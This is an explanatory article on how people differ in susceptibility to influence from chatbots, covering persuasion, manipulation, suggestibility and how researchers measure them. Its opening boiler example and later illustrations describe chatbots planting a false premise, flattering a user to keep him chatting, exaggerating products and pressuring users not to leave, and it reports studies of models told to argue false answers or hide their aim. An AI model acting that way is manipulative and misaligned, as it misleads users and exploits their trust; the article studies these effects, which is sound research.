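# Classifying people's psychological susceptibilities to influence from conversational AI

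## What it means to be susceptible to a chatbot

Conversational AI is software that exchanges messages or speech with a person over several turns. Most of it now runs on large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce more of it. Conversations with these systems can change what people believe, remember, feel, choose or do. The effects vary from person to person, and the same person may accept a suggestion late at night that they would reject in the morning. Psychologists have studied such differences for more than a century, under names such as persuadability and suggestibility. A classification of susceptibilities sorts the differences into kinds, so that researchers can measure each one and find out how far they overlap.

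Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to repair his fifteen-year-old boiler or replace it. He leans towards repair. The chatbot compares the likely cost of two more winters of call-outs with the price of a new boiler, and the comparison convinces him to replace it. It begins a later message with "since your engineer found a crack in the heat exchanger". The engineer had mentioned a noise but found no crack, yet a week later the man tells his sister about the crack. In the same message, the chatbot tells him his questions are sharper than most homeowners'. This pleases him, and he stays another twenty minutes to talk about the kitchen.

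The chatbot influenced him in three different ways. He weighed an argument and accepted it. He accepted the crack without weighing it, because a sentence about something else presupposed it. The compliment gave him a reason to keep chatting that had nothing to do with boilers. A more careful man might have checked the figures and still come away remembering the crack. Someone who dislikes flattery might have ended the chat but still believed the bad arithmetic.

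### Influence, persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Influence, in the widest sense, is any effect of a conversation with a chatbot on a person's beliefs, memories, feelings, choices or actions, whether or not anyone intended it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that almost any AI system that interacts with people will influence them.

Persuasion is a narrower term. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of experiments, counts only intentional attempts to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) adds that persuasion does not coerce and typically works through language. The requirement of intention is hard to apply to chatbots. Perhaps nobody at the company behind the model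 wanted that boiler replaced, and researchers would then have to settle whether the model itself intends anything before they could call the change of mind persuasion. Persuadability, a person's readiness to change an attitude, belief or choice in response to arguments and appeals, avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on who or what is behind them.

Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes rational persuasion as offering relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence with open goals, so that people change their minds only if the evidence survives their scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or degrades a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which deliberately causes a false belief, is one form of manipulation.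 This paper and *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) both use "persuasion" for the rational and manipulative kinds, but the 2024 paper notes that some writers reserve the word for the rational kind.

Philosophers have had trouble defining manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of their proposals into three families. The first holds that manipulation bypasses reason, perhaps by staying hidden. But nagging and guilt trips can be manipulative without being hidden, and graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking can move people without telling them anything new, yet do not seem plainly manipulative. The second family treats manipulation as trickery that induces a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or a misplaced focus of attention, as Iago does to Othello. This excludes a teenager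 who nags for a phone without deceiving anyone. The third treats manipulation as pressure short of coercion, which covers the teenager's nagging but not Iago's trickery. Several philosophers therefore count either trickery or pressure as manipulation.

Manipulation by chatbots seems to work through either trickery or pressure. A shopping assistant that exaggerates a product's benefits uses trickery, while a companion app that sends reproachful messages whenever the user tries to log off uses pressure. A person could be very susceptible to one and nearly immune to the other, so there is little reason to expect a single trait of "manipulability".

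Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. To threaten someone is to propose making them worse off if they refuse, while to make an offer is to propose making them better off if they agree. The philosopher Robert Nozick showed that whether a proposal counts as a threat or an offer can depend on the baseline it is compared with. In his example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires.

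Coercion changes a person's options, whereas manipulation interferes with how the person chooses among them. A robbery victim hands over his wallet without changing his mind about who should have it. A chatbot could deliver a threat, such as one to publish a user's private messages, but giving in to it reveals little about a person's psychology, so a classification of psychological susceptibilities can mostly leave coercion aside.

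### Why susceptible people need not be gullible

A person who accepts good advice is also being influenced. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which GPT-4 argued, over three rounds, against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Their belief fell by about a fifth, and the drop lasted at least two months. Assuming the theories were false, the people who changed their minds most ended up with more accurate beliefs, so it would be odd to call them gullible.

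Gullibility is a tendency to accept false premises when the source gives signs of being unreliable. Teunisse, Case and colleagues (2020), in *I should have known better*, built a twelve-item questionnaire to measure it and found that the items fell into two groups, persuadability and insensitivity to cues of untrustworthiness. A persuadable person who notices those cues is open-minded rather than gullible.

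Mercier (2017) argues that people are much harder to influence than is commonly thought, and that when they do accept bad information, it is mostly because it fits what they already believed and seldom because they defer too readily to others. If so, a user who agrees with a chatbot's falsehood may hardly have been influenced by it, because they would have believed it anyway.

Noticing cues protects people only if there are cues to notice. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, checked the factual claims made in thousands of persuasive conversations. The share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Marusich and colleagues found something similar when they asked 320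 people to predict strangers' incomes or students' grades with an AI's prediction in view. Adding a written explanation made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

So a measure of susceptibility must not depend on whether the change was for the better. Susceptibility combined with the prospect of harm is called vulnerability.

### Susceptibility as a difference

Susceptibility is how much a given kind of influence changes a given person in a given situation, compared with no such influence. As a formula:

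*S* = E(*Y* with the influence) − E(*Y* without it)

Here *Y* is the outcome of interest, such as agreement with a policy or confidence in a memory, and E is the expected value, the average over many repetitions. Both terms refer to the same sort of person in the same situation.

Nobody can observe one person's outcome both with and without a conversation. Experimenters get around this by randomly assigning similar people to have the conversation or not, then comparing the average outcomes. This estimates the average susceptibility of that kind of person. An individual's susceptibility remains a guess based on people who resemble them.

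Suppose researchers recruit people who generally trust AI systems and people who generally do not. Everyone rates a policy from 0 to 100. Half of each group then discusses the policy with a chatbot that argues for it, and everyone rates it again.

| Group | With the chatbot's argument | Without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | 50 → 60 | 50 → 52 | 8 |
| Low trust | 50 → 55 | 50 → 52 | 3 |

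High-trust users moved by 10 points, but their controls moved by 2 without hearing the argument, so the argument's effect is 8 points. Low-trust users moved by 5 and their controls by 2, so the effect is 3. Because the effect differs between the groups by 5 points, trust is a moderator, meaning a characteristic of the person or situation that makes the effect of an influence larger or smaller. This does not show that trust *causes* the difference, because the researchers assigned the conversation at random but did not assign trust. The trusting group may also have been younger or less interested in the policy, and either could explain the difference.

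The control group's answers may have changed because answering the question once made people think about it, or because they thought they knew what the researchers wanted to hear. Whatever the reason, a before-and-after change in chatbot users' answers includes both this drift and the chatbot's effect.

The raw changes in the table, 10 and 5, overstate the effects but put them in the right order. In other cases, raw changes can get the order wrong. Suppose a study recruits people on a bad evening, when their mood averages 30 out of 100. After an hour with a chatbot they average 42, while similar people who spent the hour some other way average 41. Contented people go from 60 to 65 with the chatbot and stay at 60 without it. The raw changes (12 against 5) make the unhappy group look far more susceptible, but the chatbot's effect is 1 point for the unhappy group and 5 for the contented group.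 People picked at an unusually low point tend to improve on their own, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The error is easy to make because distressed users are the ones many researchers worry about.

In an experiment that Noels and colleagues describe, 47% of people who read a propaganda article written by humans agreed with its thesis, but so did around 24% of people who read no article. This means about half of the readers who agreed would have done so without reading it.

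Researchers also have to specify what they are comparing the conversation with. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with an AI model about a neutral, non-political topic. Akbulut and colleagues, who ran nine studies with 10,101 people, gave theirs information cards slanted towards one side. The second comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. It would probably yield a smaller effect for the same conversation, so effects from the two designs should not be ranked together.

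### The vocabulary of measurement

A trait is a lasting characteristic, such as a general inclination to trust strangers, while a state is a passing condition, such as fatigue or grief. Either can moderate a chatbot's influence, but a single questionnaire at sign-up can at best measure traits.

Psychologists usually measure traits with a scale, a set of questions whose answers combine into one score. The General Trust Scale, for example, asks people to rate statements about others from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Reliability is the consistency of such a score. One common index, Cronbach's alpha, rises toward a maximum of 1 as answers to the different items correlate more strongly. *Conflictive Uncertainty* reports an alpha of 0.86 for the General Trust Scale, and *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud*, a study of Chinese university students, reports 0.74 for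 a twelve-item gullibility scale. An unreliable scale would put some trusting people in the low-trust group and some wary people in the high-trust group, which would shrink the 5-point difference in the table. Even a highly reliable scale may measure something other than the trait it is named after.

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Dividing an effect by it puts results from different scales into common units. If ratings of the policy have a standard deviation of 25 points, the effects of 8 and 3 points become 0.32 and 0.12 standard deviations.

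### How large the influence is

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the results of seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared messages from language models with messages from human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093), or half a point on the policy scale above.

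The comparison group heard a human persuader, so an average near zero means that language models and humans were about equally persuasive, not that language models barely influence anyone. Results varied between studies, and roughly three quarters of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. With only twelve estimates, Hölbling and colleagues could not say with any confidence where those differences came from.

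The average is also out of date. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model included was Claude Sonnet 3.7. Hackenburg and colleagues tested later models on UK policy issues between October 2025 and May 2026. Relative to the neutral chat, AI moved people's attitudes by about 14 points out of 100, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people recruited online and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. Debaters who then trained against the AI that had beaten them moved attitudes by 9.7 points. These figures are effects as the formula defines them, averaged over everyone who took part.

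Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes and how quickly. The models' replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12.

A language model also adapts to the person. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) points out that each answer from the user alters the next reply, so no two participants receive quite the same treatment, as they would from a leaflet. Part of an apparent difference in susceptibility may therefore be a difference in what people drew out of the model. The evidence on how much adaptation adds is mixed. Among the experiments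 that Noels and colleagues review, some found dialogue more persuasive than a fixed message and others found no difference. Tailoring messages to personal data helped in some studies and had no effect in others.

Constant availability matters because the effect of a single conversation fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. A chatbot that someone consults every day can renew the effect before it wears off, though it isn't yet known whether repetition sustains the effect or increases it. Many chatbots can also draw on earlier conversations. The experiments provide the least evidence about this feature because they paired people with a partner they had never met.

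## Persuadability: changing one's mind in response to arguments and appeals

A chatbot's comparison of two sums of money convinced the man with the old boiler to give up on repairing it. Psychologists have tried to measure this kind of persuadability since the 1950s, and many of the difficulties they faced then also arise with chatbots.

### The search for a persuadable personality

At Yale, Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and their colleagues studied whether some people are easy to persuade whatever the topic and whoever is speaking. In *An Overview of Persuasibility Research*, Janis and Hovland (1959) distinguished "bound" dispositions, which depend on the message or its setting, from "unbound" ones, which do not. A bound disposition may be narrow, as when club members whose leader has just embarrassed them with his manners reject praise of his manners but accept other praise of him. It may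 also be broad, as in people who welcome every optimistic remark about the future. Some dispositions depend on the speaker. In one study, students who yielded more to authority figures than to their peers tended to be more self-confident and more authoritarian.

Janis and Hovland used equations to explain the difference between unbound and bound characteristics. Each class of message would have a formula that uses a person's characteristics, each with its own weight, to predict how much their opinion will change. An unbound characteristic would have a sizeable weight in every formula, while a bound one would have a large weight in some and none in others. One conversation about one topic therefore can't establish that someone is persuadable in general.

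Low self-esteem was the leading candidate for an unbound characteristic. Several studies in the 1950s found that people who felt inadequate or socially anxious were especially easy to persuade, perhaps because they feared disapproval. Later results were inconsistent.

### Taking in a message and yielding to it

The psychologist William McGuire offered an explanation for the inconsistency in 1968. To change someone's mind, a message has to get through, which requires attention and understanding (McGuire called this reception). The person must then accept it, or yield. So:

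P(change) = P(reception) × P(yielding)

The chance of yielding is the chance that a person accepts a message once they have taken it in. A trait such as intelligence or self-esteem might well raise the chance of taking in a message and lower the chance of yielding to it, or the reverse. Intelligent people follow a complicated argument more easily, but they also find more flaws in it.

| Level of the trait | Chance of reception | Chance of yielding | Chance of change |
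|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

People with moderate levels of the trait change their minds most. Researchers would therefore conclude that the trait increases persuadability if they compared only the low and middle groups, decreases it if they compared only the middle and high groups, and has no effect if they compared only the low and high groups.

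The hump also depends on the message. Suppose the message is so simple that the three groups have chances of 0.9, 0.95 and 1 of taking it in. Their chances of changing their minds are then 0.81, about 0.48 and 0.10, so the least clever people are now by far the easiest to persuade.

Rhodes and Wood tested McGuire's model in a 1992 meta-analysis, *Self-esteem and intelligence affect influenceability*. People with moderate self-esteem changed their minds more than people with low or high self-esteem, as McGuire had predicted. More intelligent people were harder to influence, with no peak at moderate intelligence. The model can account for this if most of the messages were easy to follow. But it could also have accounted for several other results, which is a weakness unless researchers measure reception separately.

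A chatbot can rephrase an argument when the user doesn't follow it, so it should raise reception most among people who would have given up on a leaflet. In McGuire's model, these may be the people most inclined to yield. In the example above, their chance of changing their minds would rise from 0.09 to 0.81. To test this with real chatbots, experimenters would need to measure both what participants understood and what they ended up believing.

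### Careful thought and shortcuts

Someone can memorise a speech without being persuaded by it, so in the late 1960s Greenwald shifted his focus from what listeners remember to what they say to themselves while listening. Listeners are more likely to be persuaded when they silently argue for the speaker's view than when they silently object to it.

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out their elaboration likelihood model in full in 1986. It centers on "elaboration", which means thinking about the arguments in a message. People who elaborate a lot take the "central route" and change their minds if they find the arguments good. People who elaborate little take the "peripheral route" and go by something easier to judge, such as the speaker's credentials. Most cases fall somewhere between. How much people elaborate depends on whether they are willing and able to think about the message. Chaiken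 (1980) developed a similar theory, in which people who don't process a message carefully rely on simple rules such as "experts can usually be trusted".

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman tested the idea in 1981 by telling students that their university might introduce a compulsory final examination. Some students heard that it could begin the next year, and others heard that it was ten years away. Students who might have to take it responded mainly to whether the arguments were strong or weak. Those who would have left by then were influenced more by whether the proposal came from an expert commission or a high-school class.

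Caring about an issue does not always make people more responsive to good arguments, though. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, pooled the research and found that the effect depends on why people care. Strong arguments persuaded people more when the issue affected their own prospects, as the examination did, but people became harder to persuade when the issue involved their lasting values.

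People also differ in need for cognition, a general disposition to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Cacioppo and Petty's questionnaire for it includes statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". According to the elaboration likelihood model, the strength of an argument should affect high scorers more than low scorers, but a high score does not make someone hard to persuade.

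Language models often make arguments even when nobody has asked them to persuade. To study this, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, had language models play both the user and the assistant in 6,000 conversations based on questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations. All but three of 7,657 assistant replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63% of popular human answers to the same questions. Appeals to logic appeared in 69% of the models' replies and 23% of the human ones. The humans relied more on negative emotion and personal testimony.

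The near-universal rate is partly due to a broad definition, which counts encouragement and prompting someone to reflect as techniques. Long replies also have room for several techniques. The audit involved no real users, so it shows what models write but not whether it persuades anyone. The mix of techniques varied by subject. Encouragement appeared in 53% of replies about mental health, compared with about 20% overall.

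Poungpeth and colleagues oversimplify when they map the contrast onto the two routes, with humans leaning towards the peripheral and models towards the central. The routes describe what a reader does with a message, and a reader may not read a closely argued reply carefully. Petty and Cacioppo showed in 1984 that when an issue mattered little to people, nine arguments persuaded them more than three, even if the arguments were weak, because the number served as a cue. One participant in Hackenburg and colleagues' debates may have weighed the AI's dozens of claims, while another may have seen a long list with percentages and concluded that the AI knew its subject.

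So a before-and-after rating cannot show which route someone took. An experimenter could find out by giving some participants good arguments and others bad ones of the same length and polish. If both persuade a certain kind of person equally well, people of that kind are probably not weighing the arguments.

### Cialdini's principles and personal profiles

Practical research on persuasion owes much to Robert Cialdini. His 1984 book *Influence* groups the techniques of salespeople and fundraisers under six principles. People tend to return favours, act in line with earlier commitments, do what others are doing, agree with people they like, defer to authority, and want what is scarce.

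These are claims about what moves people on average. A shop that sells more by announcing "only three left" has learned that scarcity works on its customers as a group, but not which customers it works on. Several researchers have tried to turn the principles into personal profiles, with a separate score for each principle. In *The Susceptibility to Persuasion Strategies Among Arab Muslims*, participants rated 26 statements from 1 to 7, including "I am very inclined to listen to authority figures" for authority and "I try to do everything I have promised to do" for commitment. Someone could agree with the commitment statement out of ordinary decency without being easy for a salesman to persuade.

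Still, the profiles may have some practical value. Kaptein and colleagues, who introduced the scale in 2012, sent 73 people text messages to help them snack less. Snacking fell more when the messages used principles the person had scored as susceptible to than when the principles were random or mismatched. This is a better test than most questionnaires get, although the sample was small and the messages were one-way.

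A profile written for one setting needs some rewriting for another. *Is Two Better than One?* (2019) studied people who talked with software characters about films. Kaptein's questions concerned shopping, so the experimenters adapted them, leaving out three and adding one about advice from trusted websites. They also measured how persuaded people felt separately from how much their ratings had changed, which was sensible because people may not know what persuaded them.

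People's opinions of a persuasion technique seem to be a poor guide to its effect on them. In *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, participants' approval of the techniques accounted for about 1% of the variation in how susceptible they were to them, as did their scores on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers. Neither relationship remained significant when the researchers analysed the two together and controlled for other characteristics.

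### The StP-II, a questionnaire built for scams

Security researchers have long looked for characteristics that make people easy to trick. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cybersecurity* (Papatsaroucha, Nikoloudakis and colleagues, 2021) mentions agreeableness and neuroticism, among others. The most ambitious attempt at a general measure comes from research on fraud. In *We will make you like our research*, Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018) combined nine existing questionnaires on characteristics that earlier work had linked to falling for scams. The resulting Susceptibility to Persuasion scale (StP-II) has 54 items in ten subscales.

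| Subscale | Items | What it measures | Reliability (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premeditation | 6 | Thinking about future consequences | 0.79 |
| Consistency | 6 | Wanting to be consistent | 0.81 |
| Sensation seeking | 6 | Appetite for new and intense experiences | 0.68 |
| Self-control | 6 | Ability to resist impulses | 0.73 |
| Social influence | 6 | Sensitivity to what others expect and advise | 0.72 |
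| Similarity | 4 | Feelings about owning what everyone else owns | 0.82 |
| Risk preferences | 6 | Willingness to take financial and ethical risks | 0.65 |
| Attitudes towards advertising | 4 | Belief in advertising's economic value | 0.80 |
| Need for cognition | 6 | Enjoyment of effortful thinking | 0.68 |
| Uniqueness | 4 | Taste for unusual or unpopular choices | 0.67 |

The statements are typical of personality questionnaires. For example, "I am good at resisting temptation" comes from the self-control scale that Modic and colleagues drew on.

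They gave well over a hundred items to 779 online workers, about half of them born in India and nearly as many in the United States. They then discarded items that made the scale less reliable and used factor analysis, which finds groups of items that people tend to answer alike. The remaining items fell into ten groups, and the same groups appeared in a held-out part of the sample.

To test whether this stable pattern of answers is related to persuasion, Modic and colleagues recruited 6,609 volunteers through the BBC Future website. The volunteers reported which of ten kinds of scam they had come across in the past three years, how believable each had seemed, and whether they had replied or lost anything. People with higher total scores had found the scams more believable, but the score accounted for only about 5% of the variation. Sensitivity to social influence was the best predictor among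 the subscales. Each extra point on it was associated with 37% higher odds of having found at least one scam plausible, with the other subscales held constant.

Premeditation was the worst predictor of susceptibility to scams, which the questionnaire was mainly meant to assess. In the first sample, it explained more of the variation in people's answers than any other factor (27%), but it predicted none of the three stages of falling for a scam in general: believing it, replying, or losing something.

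A deeper problem with using the StP-II to measure persuadability is that respondents are not shown an argument, so their scores cannot show what difference an argument makes to them. The subscales measure possible causes of susceptibility, such as poor self-control, and experiments are needed to find out whether these matter for a particular kind of influence. The validation also relied on people's memories of scams, and those who fell for a scam might remember it differently from those who saw through it. Modic and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show whether the scale works in other contexts. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, have since given it to people who argued with chatbots, and need for cognition was the only subscale whose link with persuasion remained significant after statistical correction.

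### When the argument is sound

Being persuaded can correct a mistake, but it counts as a failure on a scale validated on scams. In a puzzle that Jones and colleagues used, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day. On which day is it half as big as it will be on day 10? Someone who answers "day 5" may change their answer after a chatbot helps them see that it must be day 9, because one more doubling completes the growth. Someone else may start with day 9 and let the chatbot talk them into day 5. A count of changed answers does not distinguish between these two cases.

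Both changes belong under persuadability, but how well a person tells good arguments from bad needs a measure of its own.

 

Suppose sound arguments move Ana by 20 points on a 100-point scale and unsound ones do not move her at all, while both kinds move Ben by 10 points. Both have an average persuadability of 10 points, but only Ben needs protecting, because unsound arguments move him. The difference between each person's responses to sound and unsound arguments distinguishes them, since it is 20 points for Ana and zero for Ben.

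Jones and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how people do on this second measure. Participants answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with an AI advisor instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants and the advisor disagreed, and the advisor's record could not distort the comparison, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. This gap was about one percentage point for people who were initially 50% confident and about 17 points for those who were initially 90% confident.

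Conversation itself seems to help people tell true answers from false ones. Among people who never learned the correct answers, the advisor's early success rate was 81% for true answers and 48% for false ones. When participants saw only a hint that named an answer without giving any reasoning, they switched to true answers 25% of the time and to false ones 32% of the time.

However, the advisors' behavior explains part of the advantage of true answers. Models instructed to defend a false answer gave up in 8% of conversations, and in more than half of those about the sourdough puzzle. Models arguing for a true answer gave up in only one of 1,467 conversations. Excluding the conversations in which models gave up left the overall advantage of truth just short of statistical significance, though it still grew with people's confidence.

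### How minds change over several turns

Most experiments record a belief before and after the conversation. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their belief after every message from GPT-5, which argued against whichever side they leaned towards. The researchers used a statistical method to sort 84 conversations into two groups of similar cases. In 44 conversations, people ended about 4 points out of 100 closer to the model's position. In the other 40, they moved about 44 points towards it, mostly early on, and then moved part of the way back.

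The method produces groups whether or not there is a natural gap between them, so these two groups may not be two distinct kinds of people. Moore and colleagues say that the overall amount of movement largely drove the split. Each participant also discussed only one proposition. Someone who held firm on whether social media make people stupid might have changed their mind on another subject, so the experiment cannot separate a topic-bound disposition from an unbound one, a distinction Janis and Hovland drew in 1959.

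Moore and colleagues also found that the more a model appealed to authority, the less people changed their minds. They saw the same pattern in a larger set of debates from an earlier study. This doesn't necessarily mean that such appeals backfire, since a model may use them more when someone is already resisting.

Researchers would like to test persuasive systems on simulated people, which is cheaper and spares real ones. Moore and colleagues found that a language model told to play the listener simulates people badly. Its stated beliefs shifted more when a persuader just repeated "This proposition is true" than when GPT-5 offered actual arguments. Their alternative tracks a small network of related beliefs. For example, if an argument makes the simulated person more confident that short videos damage attention, the program also raises their confidence that social media make people stupid.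 A language model acting as judge rated this simulation about as human-like as real participants (81 and 80 out of 100), and rated the simpler one 65. But the new simulation was barely better than the simpler one at reproducing the belief changes of particular people. Moore and colleagues also made the simulated listeners susceptible to logic, emotion or authority by design, so the simulation is not evidence that real people fall into those types.

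### Resistance

People also differ in how they resist persuasion. Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance holds that people who feel pressure on their freedom to choose become motivated to restore it, sometimes by adopting the opposite position. They usually show this through anger and counterarguing. In 1994, Marian Friestad and Peter Wright described a less emotional response, in which people cope with persuasion by using what they know about persuaders' aims and tactics. They called this persuasion knowledge. A shopper who recognises a sales pitch, for example, may discount it without getting angry.

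Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested two kinds of disclosure in an experiment with 1,500 British adults. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among participants who saw no label, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim.

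The plain AI label probably failed because nearly all participants already knew they were talking to a chatbot (at least 98% did even without the label). The instructions were new information, and participants who saw them silently argued back more and were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, but their anger hardly changed. This looks much more like persuasion knowledge than reactance, although participants reported these reactions after giving their final opinion, so the order of cause and effect is uncertain.

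Warning people about a persuasive message can also move them towards it. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) reviewed experiments in which people learned in advance that such a message was coming. Some people prepare to resist, because they want to protect their existing attitudes or fear being duped. Others shift towards the message before they hear it. If they expect a powerful appeal, agreeing early spares them the embarrassment of being won over, and a moderate position makes them look open-minded.

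A person's persuadability depends partly on what they know about the persuader's aims. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a card that takes seconds to read cut the average persuasive effect by about half. A persuadability score from a study that hid the chatbot's purpose may not predict much about how the same person would respond to a chatbot they knew was working for a campaign.

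## Suggestibility: taking in what a question or remark implies

The man with the old boiler came to believe that its heat exchanger was cracked, though he had heard no argument for it. Suggestibility is the readiness to accept what someone implies or presupposes into one's beliefs or memories without assessing it. It differs from persuadability, which concerns arguments and appeals that a listener can judge good or bad.

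### Suggestion, compliance and conformity

Suppose instead that the man knows there is no crack. The chatbot keeps mentioning one, and he eventually types "fine, because of the crack" so that he can ask about prices. This is compliance, which means going along with something without believing it. Or suppose the chatbot tells him that most of his neighbours have replaced their boilers, and he replaces his because they did. This is conformity, or following a group, and it may change what someone believes or only what they do.

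Conformity can affect memory. Battista, Lanciano and colleagues (2026), in *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch*, review research on witnesses who learn what other witnesses reported seeing. They may adopt details from those accounts, and some have blamed an innocent person whom another witness accused.

Compliance and suggestibility are hard to tell apart from outside. *Italian adaptation of the Multidimensional Iowa Suggestibility Scale (MISS)* (Liuzza, Tolomeo and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone who privately accepts a suggestion may behave just like someone who is only doing what others expect. Memory researchers have run into this problem with the misinformation effect, in which misleading information received after an event changes what people later report about it. *Face/Off*, a study of deepfaked films, recounts a classic example. After watching a recording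 of a car accident, people gave higher estimates of the cars' speed if the question said the cars "smashed" into each other than if it said they "hit" each other. Those who heard "smashed" were also more likely to remember broken glass, though there was none.

Some of these people may have said what they thought the experimenters wanted. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The misinformation effect* with a video of a crash made in the game Grand Theft Auto. Participants later read statements from supposed fellow witnesses, some of which named the wrong traffic sign. Misled participants were less likely than others to report the correct sign. In a second experiment, the researchers offered four possible answers instead of two and let participants bet points on them, which gave people a reason to report what they remembered. The effect shrank but did not disappear. So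 the usual misinformation effect probably includes some compliance, but part of it is a real change in what people remember.

Psychologists disagree about what happens to the original memory. The misleading detail may overwrite it or block access to it. Or both may survive, but the person recalls the newer one more easily or forgets which came from the event and which from a later conversation. If both survive, the right reminder might help the boiler man recall his engineer's actual words.

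### Several kinds of suggestibility

Research on suggestibility began with hypnosis in the nineteenth century, but the word now covers more than hypnosis. Hypnotic suggestibility is responsiveness to suggestions, such as "your arm is getting heavy", made after a hypnotic induction. Interrogative suggestibility is a tendency to accept misleading information during questioning. Sensory suggestibility is a tendency to perceive what is suggested, such as smelling mint in plain water after an experimenter asks how strong the mint is.

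*Revisiting The Domain Of Suggestion* (2025), a meta-analysis, describes a common division of suggestibility into direct and indirect kinds. Direct suggestibility is responsiveness to open verbal suggestions, with or without hypnosis, while indirect suggestibility is responsiveness to hidden influence and includes the interrogative and sensory kinds. In *Factor structure of suggestibility revisited*, Polczyk tested 115 people over two sessions and found that direct and indirect suggestibility were uncorrelated. If this is right, people who respond strongly to hypnosis are no more likely than others to accept a chatbot's false premise.

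Some other measures that seem related are not correlated. According to *The Prefrontal Cortex and Suggestion*, a review of hypnosis and placebo effects, measures of placebo response do not correlate with measures of hypnotic suggestibility. Two kinds of false memory also seem to be separate. In a popular laboratory task, people study a list such as "bed, rest, awake" and later remember seeing "sleep", which was not on it. *False Memory ≠ False Memory* reports that people who make this error are no more prone than others to the misinformation effect, and *Age-related changes in susceptibility to false memories in different tasks* found the same among younger adults tested online.

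That second study also shows that researchers could easily mistake a habit of answering for a trait. False memories in the word-list task correlated with false memories in another task, but in both tasks people had to say whether an item was old or new, and some people are quick to say "old". Once the researchers corrected for this, the correlation disappeared. A chatbot experiment in which every false memory is a "yes" has the same weakness, unless a control group answers the same questions.

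The correlations may be low partly because the measures are poor. Liuzza and colleagues note that decades of statistical work have produced no agreed structure, and that the studies are hard to compare because they differ so much in design, sample and measures.

Suggestibility looks more like a single trait when it is measured by questionnaire. The Multidimensional Iowa Suggestibility Scale asks people how much they are affected by advertisements, friends, frightening films and other people's sensations. When Liuzza and colleagues gave an Italian version to samples of 345 and 277 people, the answers fitted a model with one general factor behind all the subscales. But the answers are people's opinions of their own suggestibility, and someone who thinks they are impressionable may agree with most of the statements. The scale also includes "I can be convinced by a good argument", which describes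 persuadability and is arguably a sign of good sense.

### The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale

The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson developed the best-known test of interrogative suggestibility, partly for use with witnesses and suspects. It measures what people do under questioning, so it doesn't rely on how they describe themselves. Its two versions use the same procedure with different stories, one about a woman who is attacked and robbed of her handbag on holiday in Spain, and the other about a couple who save a neighbour's boy from a bicycle accident.

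The examiner reads the story aloud and asks the person to repeat everything they remember. About 50 minutes later, the person usually recalls the story again. The examiner then asks 20 questions, 15 of them leading. *Evaluating autobiographical skills and their relationship with suggestibility in children* gives examples from the bicycle story. "Did the boy's bicycle get damaged when it fell to the ground?" encourages the person to say yes, which the story does not support. "Did John grab the boy's arm or shoulder?" offers a choice between two wrong answers. The other five questions, such as whether the couple were called Anna and John, are neutral.

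The examiner then tells the person, however well they have done, that they have made a number of mistakes, that the questions have to be repeated, and that they should try to be more accurate. The examiner asks all 20 questions again.

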